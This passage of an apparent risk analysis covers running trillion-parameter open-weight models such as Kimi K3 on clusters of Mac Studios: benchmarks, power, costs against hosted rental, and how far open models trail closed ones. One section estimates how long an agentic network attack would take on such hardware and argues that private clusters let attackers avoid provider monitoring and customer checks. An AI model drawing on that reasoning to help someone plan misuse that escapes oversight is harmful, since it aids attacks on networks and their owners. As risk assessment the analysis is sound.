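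Creative Strategies reported a wait of about two seconds for Kimi K2 Thinking on four of the older machines. At the M3 Ultra's calculating speed, the four machines could have processed at most about 3,250 tokens in that time, so the result applies to a short question and is a poor guide to the wait after an agent opens a large code project.

Long prompts also take up memory. Apple ran two smaller models on a single machine with 65,536 tokens of context. Qwen 3.8 needed 68 gigabytes, including 54 for its parameters, and Mistral Medium 3.5 needed 158, including 128 for its parameters. The remaining 14 and 30 gigabytes were for the conversation and other working data.

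Meta tried some complete tasks on the Macs. Using Meta's coding agent, Muse Code, the model fixed bugs and added features in Ice Cubes, an open-source iPhone app for the social network Mastodon. It also operated the video editor DaVinci Resolve, going through footage frame by frame to find the best moments and crop them. These examples show that the set-up can do more than answer questions, but Meta chose the tasks and didn't report in its announcement how long they took or how often the agent failed.

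### Power

Apple measured peak power of about 300 watts for the M5 Ultra machine and 200 for the M3 Ultra when each ran the two smaller models on its own. Four M5 Ultra machines would draw at most about 1,200 watts, less than many electric heaters. Running at that level all day, they would use 29 kilowatt-hours, about as much as an average American home uses in a day.

The machines probably draw less power in real use than Apple's figure suggests. Creative Strategies recorded a peak below 450 watts for its cluster of four M3 Ultras, a little over half of four times Apple's figure for one machine. One likely reason is that the chips spend much of their time waiting for each other. Geerling found that one of these machines uses less than 10 watts when idle.

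At 450 watts and 25 tokens per second, generating a million tokens would take about 5 kilowatt-hours. Four M5 Ultras at full power would need about 9 kilowatt-hours to generate a million tokens with Muse Spark Open. Creative Strategies praises the cluster's efficiency for a single user, but estimates that a server with Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips would have at least 50 times the throughput at 50 times the power. By that estimate, the server would need no more energy per token than the Macs, provided it had enough users to keep it busy.

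### Nvidia and AMD machines

The obvious alternatives, Nvidia's DGX Spark and desktops with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 chip, have at most 128 gigabytes of memory each. Geerling compared one M3 Ultra Mac Studio with a pair of Dell computers that use GB10, the chip in the DGX Spark, and with a small cluster of Framework desktops that use the AMD chip. He found that the Mac was faster and more efficient than the Dell pair, and that it had more computing power than the entire Framework cluster while drawing half as much electricity.

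Four Sparks together have as much memory as the largest M3 Ultra Mac Studio, but only a third more memory bandwidth. Running DeepSeek V3.1 at 4.5 bits per parameter, they could generate at most 52 tokens per second, ignoring network delay, while the Mac's theoretical limit is 39. The Mac reached only 21 in practice, so four Sparks might well be no faster than the Mac.

Nvidia's machines have better networking. Their ports hold cables more firmly than Thunderbolt ports do. They also work with a central switch, so a cluster can grow beyond four machines without a cable between every pair. An owner who needed a terabyte of memory could connect eight Sparks through a switch.

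The M5 Ultra largely removes the Spark's advantage in processing prompts. At 4.6 times the M3 Ultra's computing speed, it could perform roughly 120 trillion operations per second, slightly more than Willison's figure for the Spark.

Some experienced developers expected links between desktop computers to be too slow for tensor parallelism. In May 2026 the programmer antirez bet that the method was "not viable at all" between two Macs or two Sparks, because Nvidia's data-centre links are so much faster. Apple's October result shows that it works on Macs, as Geerling's test had already suggested. He may still be right about Sparks, and the gap between 36.73 tokens per second and the theoretical maximum shows that his concern about communication was reasonable.

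### Kimi K3 and the present limit

Kimi K3 is about the largest model anyone can hope to run on four desktop machines today. Its developer, Moonshot AI, released the weights in July 2026. 爱范儿's *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026) reports that the download is about 1.56 terabytes and that Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips used in data centres. The article calculates that the weights alone would fill the memory of 25 Mac minis with 64 gigabytes each.

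It also points out that most people who said they were running DeepSeek R1 at home were using much smaller models, which DeepSeek had released alongside the full one. K3 was released without smaller versions, so anyone who wants to use it has to run the full 2.8-trillion-parameter model.

Four 512-gigabyte Mac Studios have 2,048 gigabytes of memory in total, enough for K3's weights with 488 to spare. Three of them have 1,536 gigabytes, as does the mixed cluster that Apple lent to Geerling, which is 24 too few. But even with four machines, each would hold 390 gigabytes of weights, close to the limit that macOS probably recommends for the graphics unit (roughly 385 to 415 gigabytes, by the estimate in the previous section). The owner could exceed that limit but would risk slowdowns in long conversations.

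There seems to be no published test of K3 on four such Macs, but its speed can be estimated from its design. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, and for each token it picks 16 of 896 experts. These numbers imply that every token uses the same 55 billion parameters, plus 49 billion in the chosen experts. If the shared parameters are stored at 16 bits each and the experts' at 4.25, the file should be 1.57 terabytes, which is almost exactly its real size.

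On those assumptions, K3 requires reading about 136 gigabytes per token, so four M5 Ultras could generate at most 35 tokens per second. Muse Spark Open reached between a fifth and a little under half of its own maximum speed, depending on the precision assumed for its shared parameters. If K3 reached a similar share, it would generate 7 to 15 tokens per second, which is slow for an agent but comfortable for reading.

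People have already run K3 on more modest hardware. The server Downing describes uses two older gaming graphics cards and Optane, a discontinued type of Intel memory module that is slower than ordinary memory but can hold much more. Moving nearly half of the model into ordinary memory made it 41% faster, at 3.11 tokens per second, so it had been running at about 2.2. At the higher speed it takes almost three minutes to write 500 tokens and could produce about 270,000 in a day.

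A single Mac can also run K3, because experts that aren't in use can stay on disk. gavamedia's *deltafin*, a free program, downloads experts over the internet as the model needs them and keeps them on the Mac's drive. A modified version by argonautlabsai focuses on reading experts from fast drives and includes benchmarks.

This is bound to be very slow. The experts chosen for one token total about 26 gigabytes. A drive that reads 7 gigabytes per second would take 3.7 seconds to load them, or about 3 seconds if a 512-gigabyte Mac already had a fifth of the experts in memory. An answer of 1,000 tokens would take close to an hour. A long prompt would use nearly every expert, so the drive would have to read well over a terabyte, and the first word would take about three minutes to appear. The first run would be much slower, because downloading 26 gigabytes takes three and a half minutes even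 on a gigabit internet connection.

K3's size therefore limits speed more than access. An interactive coding agent is useless at three seconds per token, but someone who wants a few answers can already get them from one computer by leaving it running overnight.

### How far to trust the numbers

Apple was involved in all of the Mac cluster results in the table. It supplied machines with the same mix of memory sizes to Geerling and Creative Strategies, and ran the October tests itself. Still, Geerling published unflattering details as well as good speeds, and the two outside tests of Kimi K2 Thinking agree fairly well, at 28.3 and about 25 tokens per second. Anyone could also buy the M3 Ultra machines and check the results.

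The M5 Ultra results are harder to check because the machines have been hard to get. Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio*, published on 10 November, reports waits of 13 to 15 weeks for a new Mac Studio. It covers tests of a single 256-gigabyte machine, so it can't show how well four work together. But there is little reason to doubt the figure of 36.73 tokens per second, because it is well below the hardware's theoretical limit and in line with the older machines' results.

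A bigger problem is that these benchmarks are so short. Apple's example test command generates 128 tokens. If the Muse Spark Open runs were the same length, the four-machine cluster wrote for about 3.5 seconds. That is long enough to measure speed, but too short to show whether the machines would overheat or lose their connection during an overnight task. Tom's Hardware used a more realistic test, AgentPerf-Local, which replays recorded sessions of AI agents at work. Most of the work in those sessions is reading prompts, whereas the headline figures for Mac clusters are all writing speeds.

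Testing one request at a time also understates how much text a machine can produce. Classmethod sent eight requests at once to the DGX Spark and got 88.61 tokens per second in total, 7.6 times the speed of a single request. Each request slowed by only 3%, because the machine could read each parameter once and use it for all eight.

A mixture-of-experts model would gain less. Muse Spark Open uses 8 of 256 experts in each relevant layer (Fernandez, *Muse Spark Open*, 2026). If the experts needed by each of eight conversations were independent, the conversations would need about 57 different experts between them, and the machines would have to read about seven times as much expert data as for one conversation. They would still save on reading the parameters that every token uses and on the number of messages between machines. Running several agents at once on a Mac cluster should therefore produce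 more than 36.73 tokens per second in total, though probably far less than eight times as much.

### Reliability

Geerling wrote that the Macs performed very well when they worked, but they were unreliable. EXO sometimes failed to load a model, and he was glad to have a script that could quickly restart the whole cluster. When he ran a standard supercomputing benchmark over Thunderbolt without RDMA, both machines crashed and rebooted after about a minute. The benchmark ran successfully over ordinary Ethernet, where four machines were 2.8 times as fast as one.

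Some of the trouble came from prerelease software, which improved while he was testing. But Thunderbolt plugs also come loose easily, and he found no way to install a macOS upgrade remotely without clicking through the screens on each machine. He doesn't give a failure rate, so it's hard to say how long a cluster would have run unattended in December 2025, let alone a year later. Occasional crashes are a nuisance for an individual who can restart a failed job, but they don't prevent the work.

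### What 4-bit storage does to quality

Neither Geerling nor Apple scored the models' answers. Apple's tests measured the wait for the first token, writing speed and peak power, so they can't show whether the 4-bit Muse Spark Open is as capable as the 16-bit original.

The rounding is coarse. In NVFP4, the format Apple used, each stored value must be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these, before the scaling factor is applied. A parameter that should be 5 becomes 4 or 6, an error of 20%. A model can still work because each output depends on thousands of parameters, and many of the errors cancel out.

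How much quality is lost also depends on when the rounding happens. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K3 with 4-bit weights, so people running those files at home use the same parameters that Moonshot released. Muse Spark Open was released at 16 bits, and others have to compress it to fit it on two Macs. Different 4-bit versions may also vary in quality. The labels on Unsloth's version indicate that Unsloth used an importance matrix, which is made by running sample text through the model to find which parameters need the most careful rounding.

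Small losses could matter more for agents than for chat, because errors accumulate over a long task. Suppose a task has 100 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete the task 37% of the time. If quantization reduced the success rate per step to 98.5%, the completion rate would fall to 22%. A test of short questions could easily miss a difference of half a percentage point. Measuring the loss would require running the same long tasks on the 16-bit and 4-bit versions.

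Hobbyists also go below 4 bits, and antirez describes a class of capable models that fit into 128 gigabytes at about 2 bits per parameter. At exactly 2 bits, Muse Spark Open would take 204 gigabytes and fit on one Mac Studio, while Kimi K3 would take 700 gigabytes and fit on two. But 2 bits allow only four values per parameter, so the loss of quality is likely to be considerably larger than at 4 bits.

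## What a desktop cluster costs and what it adds to rented access

The two 512-gigabyte Mac Studios in Meta's announcement cost $44,598 before tax. Four of them, the fewest that could hold Kimi K3, cost $89,196. Meta's setup guide for Muse Spark Open also supports four 256-gigabyte machines, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*. These are cheaper, at $10,799 each or $43,196 for four. Doubling the memory of one 256-gigabyte machine costs more than buying a second one (Udinmwen, 2026, *Two 256GB M5 Ultra systems cost $701 less than one 512GB model*).

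The four smaller Macs should also be faster than the pair. They have the same total memory but twice as many chips reading from it, and each would hold only about 123 gigabytes of the model. They should therefore match the 36.73 tokens per second that Apple measured on four machines. They need six cables, which cost $70 each according to Geerling. Their main drawback is that K3 would not fit.

### Memory prices in 2026

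In March 2025, a 512-gigabyte Mac Studio with the older M3 Ultra chip cost $9,499. A year later, during a worldwide memory shortage, Apple stopped selling that version, and by May it had also dropped the 256-gigabyte one. When 512 gigabytes returned in October 2026, the price was $12,800 higher. TechRadar calculates that the upgrade from 96 to 512 gigabytes rose from $9.62 per gigabyte to $37.26, or 3.9 times as much. It also cites figures from the market research firm IDC showing that memory costs rose roughly 350% in a year, so Apple may just be passing on its own costs.

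The four machines Apple lent Geerling, two with 512 gigabytes of memory and two with 256, would have cost $33,196 in 2025 with the smallest drives. (His figure of almost $40,000 included larger drives.) The same mix with M5 Ultra chips now costs $66,196. The new machines are faster, but the minimum price of running a trillion-parameter model at home has risen, which is unusual for computers.

Nvidia's DGX Station, a desktop computer with 748 gigabytes of memory, went on sale for almost $91,100. One could hold the 4-bit version of Muse Spark Open, though only part of its memory is the fast kind attached to the graphics chip.

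After such a year, launch prices are a poor guide to what Nvidia's DGX Spark and the desktops with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 chip cost now. Matching the memory of the four smaller Macs would take eight of these 128-gigabyte machines, so they would save money only if they cost less than about $5,400 each, including networking. Eight Sparks would also have less than half the Macs' combined memory bandwidth. Their attraction is the amount of AI software that runs on them. In Tom's Hardware's *Exploring Apple Silicon's local AI performance with the Mac Studio* (2026), the reviewers give this as one reason they have generally favoured machines with the Spark's chip for local AI development.

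### The cost of a million tokens

A cluster running nonstop at 36.73 tokens per second generates 3.17 million tokens a day, or 3.47 billion in three years. Spread over three years of output, the cost of the four smaller Macs comes to $12.43 per million tokens. Assuming Apple's figure for peak power and a price of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity adds $1.82, for a total of about $14.

Hosting companies charge much less for the same model. ModelIndex.ai's *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed five hosts the day after the model's release, all charging $1.25 per million tokens read and $4.25 per million written. Doubleword's *Open-weight models, wholesale prices* lists the same prices for a sixth company. Meta's standard prices for its own hosted Muse Spark 1.3 are the same, so the hosts may be matching Meta's prices rather than basing theirs on their own costs.

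Meta also offers a "contributor" tier, which LiteLLM's *Day 0 support* lists at 10 cents per million tokens read and 20 cents per million written. On this tier, Meta may use customers' prompts and the model's answers to improve its products, according to OpenRouter's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor*. Customers who don't want that pay 21 times as much per token written, and people who want no company to handle their prompts pay even more.

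| Way of running the model | Paid up front | Cost per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 from Meta, contributor tier | nothing | $0.20 |
| Muse Spark Open from a hosting company | nothing | $4.25 |
| Four 256 GB Macs | $43,196 | $14 |
| Two 512 GB Macs | $44,598 | $16 to $28 |
| Four 512 GB Macs | $89,196 | $27 |

The figures for the Macs are for machines that generate one answer at a time, day and night, for three years. Someone who uses the four smaller machines for eight hours a day would pay about $39 per million tokens. Running several conversations at once would lower the cost, but to match the hosts' price of $4.25, the cluster would need to produce about 3.4 times as many tokens as it does with one conversation.

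Owning a cluster compares better with renting for reading than for writing, because a Mac reads much faster than it writes. RigBase's *Apple M5 Ultra 64-core 256GB (oMLX oQ6e + MTP)* (2026) lists one machine that reads about 4,100 tokens per second with a smaller model and writes 96.5. For Muse Spark Open on four machines, the chips' computing speed limits reading to about 5,900 tokens per second, and slow links might cut that to a fifth. Even at the lower speed, reading a million tokens would cost the owner about 45 cents, well under the hosts' $1.25. A cluster that was always busy would break even at roughly 9 to 12 new tokens read for each token written. Summarising large archives could well reach that ratio, but ordinary chat would not.

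Three years may be too long to assume. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected the prices of running models on standard tests from April 2024 to late 2025. Among the models that gave the best performance for their price, the cost of a given test score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. If that continued, hosted output that costs $4.25 now would cost 85 cents or less after a year.

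The owner of a cluster would get part of that benefit by downloading newer models that do more with the same hardware. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of about 3 per year to such improvements and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition, which don't help someone who has already bought a cluster. Their data end before the worst of the memory shortage, though, and anyone who bought a 512-gigabyte Mac in 2025 could probably have sold it a year later at little or no loss.

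### Renting the chips

A customer can rent graphics processors (GPUs) in a data centre by the hour, instead of paying for tokens, and install any model on them. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) cites an Anthropic project that used about 2,200 GPU-hours and cost roughly $4,400, or about $2 per GPU-hour. Rates vary a good deal by chip, and the newest chips probably cost more.

Eight GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold the 4-bit Muse Spark Open. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost $16 an hour, so the price of the four smaller Macs would pay for 2,700 hours. That is 112 days of continuous use, or eight hours a week for six and a half years.

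A rented server is also much faster when it handles many conversations at once. Creative Strategies estimates 50 times the throughput of its four-Mac cluster, which implies about 1,250 tokens per second, or 108 million a day. At $16 an hour, that would cost $3.56 per million tokens, close to what the hosts charge. A single user with one conversation would leave most of this capacity idle and pay far more per token.

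### How long an attack would take

The speed of a desktop cluster hardly matters for some kinds of misuse, because the cluster can generate a 2,000-token answer to a dangerous question in less than a minute. Speed matters more when a model works as an agent, trying one approach after another for hours.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests what AI models can do, gave models up to 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at a narrow hacking task in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It gave them 100 million for each attempt at "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

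Most of the 100-million-token budget for an attack of this kind goes to reading, because an agent rereads the record of its earlier work at every step. A four-Mac cluster would seem almost useless for such an attack if it had to write all 100 million tokens, which would take 31.5 days.

A 100-million-token run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost AISI roughly $85, and Crosley lists both models at $25 per million tokens written. Even if reading had been free, that would have paid for at most about 3.4 million written tokens, or 3.4% of the budget. The table applies the same share to Muse Spark Open on four Macs.

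| Token budget per attempt | Time if the model writes every token | Time if it writes 3.4% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 19 hours | 39 minutes |
| 50 million | 16 days | 13 hours |
| 100 million | 31.5 days | 26 hours |

The last column leaves out reading time. If the cluster kept the earlier conversation in memory, it would need to read only the new text at each step, which should add little time. If it reread everything at each step, the 100-million-token run would take another 5 to 23 hours. Long conversations also slow down writing, and another model might write more than Opus did. Still, one or two days is a much better estimate than a month, and it isn't far from the human expert's 20 hours.

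A hosted run of Muse Spark Open would cost about $29, assuming the same mix of tokens and the hosts' lower rate of 15 cents per million for text the model has already read. The same run would cost about $48 on the cluster if the machines stayed busy for three years. An attacker who used the cluster for only a few runs would still pay $43,196. That would buy more than 900 hosted runs with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, at AISI's estimate of $46 each. A run with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, cost $1.19.

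Neither of those two models completed the simulated attack. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The network had no active defenders, and Kimi K3 started with access to it.

K3 would run at an estimated 7 to 15 tokens per second on four 512-gigabyte Macs. At that speed, an attempt that involves writing 3.4 million tokens would take about three to six days. Crosley calculates that ten independent attempts, each with a one-in-ten chance of success, would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. Running ten attempts one after another on the Macs would take four to eight weeks, while someone using a hosting company could run them all at once and finish in days.

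Slower hardware reduces an attacker's chance of success only gradually. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about 5 points per doubling, so an attacker whose hardware was half as fast would lose about 5 points in the same amount of time.

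This pattern comes from the best closed models of late 2025, and weaker models may gain less from extra time. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of the network attack but stalled well short of the end, so a faster computer would mostly get a model like it to that point sooner.

### Who gains from owning the machines

Renting is the better choice for most people, including most criminals. It costs less unless they have an enormous amount of text to process, it needs no money up front, and it can handle many tasks at once. A fraudster writing to thousands of victims needs to produce many messages quickly, and occasionally losing an account may cost less than buying $43,000 worth of computers.

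Owning a cluster adds more for people who need to be sure that no other company handles their prompts. Creative Strategies concluded that its cluster made no financial sense for one person running Kimi K2 Thinking, but made a good deal of sense for someone very cautious about data privacy. For someone planning a serious crime, a single flagged conversation could lead to a police visit. Such a person is likely to want to run a few long, sensitive tasks, which suit a slow private machine.

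Some offices already have the hardware. Creative Strategies gives the example of a production company where four people each have a Mac Studio for their normal work. Linking those machines to run a model overnight costs little more than the electricity, about $2 per million tokens written, which is less than half the hosted price. The company would pay that bill, so an employee who misused the cluster would pay nothing.

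### Whether rental already offers much the same

One argument against worrying about desktop clusters is that renting a bare GPU server already provides most of this privacy. The customer installs the model, with or without its safeguards, and the rental company doesn't normally process the prompts. If the company also accepts customers without finding out who they are, a cluster at home adds very little risk.

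This argument depends on how carefully rental companies check their customers, and there is little public evidence about that. In its announcement, Meta names the companies that host Muse Spark Open but doesn't mention customer checks. Governments have considered requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, which suggests checks are not yet universal. When a customer pays by card, a bank normally has the cardholder's name, but a criminal may use someone else's card.

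The assessment of K3 by AISI and its American counterpart is better evidence that hosting a model doesn't guarantee effective filtering. They published it before Moonshot had released the weights, so they must have tested a copy under some company's control. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from developing exploits or attacking the simulated network. However, the government testers may have had special access, and an anonymous customer who ran the same tests might have lost their account.

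The critics are probably right about an attacker who needs a server for only a few days and can rent it under a false name. Even then, the rental company knows when the server ran and how the customer paid. It can shut the server down, and the police can ask it for a copy of the disk. When somebody buys four desktop computers, Apple learns only about the purchase, which is an ordinary one for film editors.

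Stricter checks on rental would make this difference more important, because they would push some attackers to buy hardware. Those attackers would need at least $43,196 and would probably have to wait several weeks for delivery.

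## How far self-run models trail the best models

A $43,196 desktop cluster still runs a weaker model than the best hosted one. Researchers usually estimate the lag by finding when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's test score. On broad collections of tests, the best open-weight model of any size is about three months behind, and the best one that fits a desktop cluster is three to six months behind, depending on the cluster. The latest estimate for a single gaming graphics card, from August 2025, is 6 to 12 months. Private tests and long tasks often give longer lags.

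### Open-weight models of any size

The newest estimate comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). He used an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that puts older and newer models on one scale. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well to the release of the open model's weights.

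Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's successor to Kimi K3, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared. Estimates can therefore differ by a month or more depending on whether they count to the release date or to the present.

The lag at launch has no clear trend. Raschka puts it at 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 days for Kimi K3 in July 2026. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, estimated an average lag of three months in October 2025 and later estimated four months for the first part of 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows more improvement, from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June 2026, but DeepSeek V3 had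 the longest lag on its chart.

A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability when closed models are improving fast. The four-month lag Epoch AI found corresponded to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record on that index to 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), five points above October's best score.

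### Models that fit a desktop cluster

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the same number as K3. If Moonshot stored them in the same way, the model should fit on four 512-gigabyte Macs, as K3 does, and the owner of those Macs would be about three months behind the best models.

The cheaper clusters, with about a terabyte of memory in total, need a smaller model. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, has 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active. It would take up 660 gigabytes at 4.8 bits per parameter, the level used in Apple's version of Muse Spark Open. Raschka found it 175 days, or about six months, behind at launch. A Chinese model of similar size may score higher, so six months is best treated as an upper limit for these clusters. Any quality lost in compressing a model to 4 bits would add to the lag.

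Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October and introduced it as the most capable American open-weight model to date. Ergo took that position 47 days later. Closed models had first reached Ergo's score on 9 June. Muse Spark Open scores lower than Ergo, so it was at least 128 days behind closed models when it was released.

Muse Spark Open also trailed the Chinese models. *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3* (Aleinikov, 2026) lists its score as 39 on the version of Artificial Analysis's main index in use at the time, compared with 44 for Kimi K3 and 45 for GLM-5.3. But it was cheaper, at $0.84 per test task compared with $2 for its rivals.

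### Models for one gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models small enough to run on one top gaming graphics card matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Nvidia's RTX 5090, one such card, then cost under $2,500. Epoch AI used four measures: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), MMLU-Pro (a broad exam), Artificial Analysis's index, and LMArena, a site where visitors see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one.

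The measured lag depends on the test. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. According to Epoch AI's data, a model that fits on one graphics card matched its scores on GPQA-Diamond and Artificial Analysis's index after six and a half months, on MMLU-Pro after eight, and on LMArena after ten.

QwQ-32B-Preview was the first to match GPT-4o on both of the quicker measures, but its LMArena rating was 1,169, compared with 1,343 for GPT-4o. Voters would prefer GPT-4o about 73% of the time, according to the standard formula for such ratings. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

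Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of its studies, includes no newer estimate of the lag for models that run on a single graphics card. Small models have improved since August 2025, but closed models have too, so there is no good reason to assume the lag is now shorter.

### Why one model can be both two and eight months behind

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model matched closed models that were about two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), put it about eight months behind.

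CAISI treated models as students and test tasks as exam questions. It estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, using the formula

> probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The comparison gave equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, the best closed model tested, scored 1,260. On this scale, that gap means GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. If V4 Pro would solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

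| Who measured DeepSeek V4 Pro, and on what | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, tests it selected | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, Artificial Analysis's index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| AISI, narrow hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| CAISI, five fields | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| AISI, 32-step network attack | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 7 months |

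CAISI is an American agency and may be biased against a Chinese model, but it chose its tests before seeing the results. Its scores suggest that V4 Pro falls further behind on unfamiliar tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software, V4 Pro scored 74% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 44% and 60%. Both tests involve practical programming, so the type of work alone probably doesn't explain the wider gap. Developers may train on material that resembles the public tests, even if they don't copy the questions.

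*How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 tests. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones.

Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its main index in October so that 60% of it uses private test sets or held-out answers. The gap between the best closed model and the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, but its weights were not yet available. Among models whose weights were available, the highest score was 32, below Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5. The wider gap can't be attributed to the private tests alone, because the new version also added difficult scientific work. Kimi K3.1 Pro still beat every closed model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, with 67%, slightly more than the 65.7% Moonshot had reported, as Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1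 Pro*.

Popular comparisons can flatter open models even more. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the top American models in Arena's test of building web pages. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI reported that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Building a good-looking web page and carrying out a long break-in require different skills, and open models tend to do worse at long jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that when Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined work.

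Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, might explain some of this. A model trained this way could learn to handle familiar questions without gaining the skills for a long, unfamiliar job. The Decoder connects K3's hacking results with US science adviser Michael Kratsios's accusation that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's technology. The results are consistent with that accusation, but also with K3 having had less training in hacking.

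AISI, however, made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Many users also need a model only to be good enough for a particular job, and once an open model can do that job, a remaining lag of three or eight months makes little difference. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, argues that open models are always catching up because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, but that the cost of a task falls sharply once an open model can do it.

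### The lag in hacking ability

Among dangerous skills, hacking has the most estimates of how far open models lag. In October 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, compared models on a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch AI's index. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, led the open models with 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

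In July, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The range reflects two kinds of test. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on 70 narrow tasks, but only a nearly seven-month-old one on long attacks. AISI considers the long-attack result weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests.

The newest result falls in the same range. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Claude Mythos 5 dates from June, five months before Moonshot released the Kimi weights. According to Maier, Moonshot says it deliberately reduced Kimi's ability to write working exploits before release, so the lag might otherwise have been shorter.

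There is less evidence on other dangerous skills. The non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 a few months behind closed models on biology tasks as well as hacking, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### Larger flagships and better small models

The strongest open-weight models are growing faster than the memory of desktop computers. Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters in July 2024, DeepSeek V3 had 671 billion that December, Kimi K2 Thinking had a trillion in November 2025, and Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion in July 2026. That is a sevenfold increase in two years. The largest Mac Studio has had 512 gigabytes of memory since March 2025.

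The cluster Apple demonstrated in late 2025 could run Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI had just rated the most capable Chinese model. Today's best open-weight model, K3, fits only on the most expensive four-Mac cluster, and a model twice its size wouldn't fit at all. Further compression can't help much because K3's weights are already stored at about 4 bits each.

But models of a given size are also improving. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro stronger than K3 mainly through further training, without adding parameters. Ergo came out four months after K3 and has only 39% as many parameters, yet it must score higher on Raschka's index, because closed models reached K3's score in April 2026 but didn't reach Ergo's until June.

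Smaller models can improve just as quickly. In Epoch AI's data, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from July 2025 matched OpenAI's o1 on Artificial Analysis's index less than eight months after o1's release. However, no model of that size had yet matched o1 on the other three measures.

Improvements in smaller models probably matter more to owners of the cheaper clusters than growth in the largest ones. If the pattern of K3 and Ergo continues, these owners will get each new level of ability some months after the best open-weight model reaches it. They could still fall further behind closed models if only the very largest open models keep up.

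### One capability, dated by each lag

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts in April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

Among open-weight models of any size, Kimi K3 had its single success in July, and Moonshot released its weights at the end of that month. The lag was therefore three to four months for a first success, though not for equal reliability. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found a similar lag for a related skill, with about five months between Mythos Preview and an open-weight model that was strong at building complete exploits on its own. They work for Anthropic, which sells a competing closed model.

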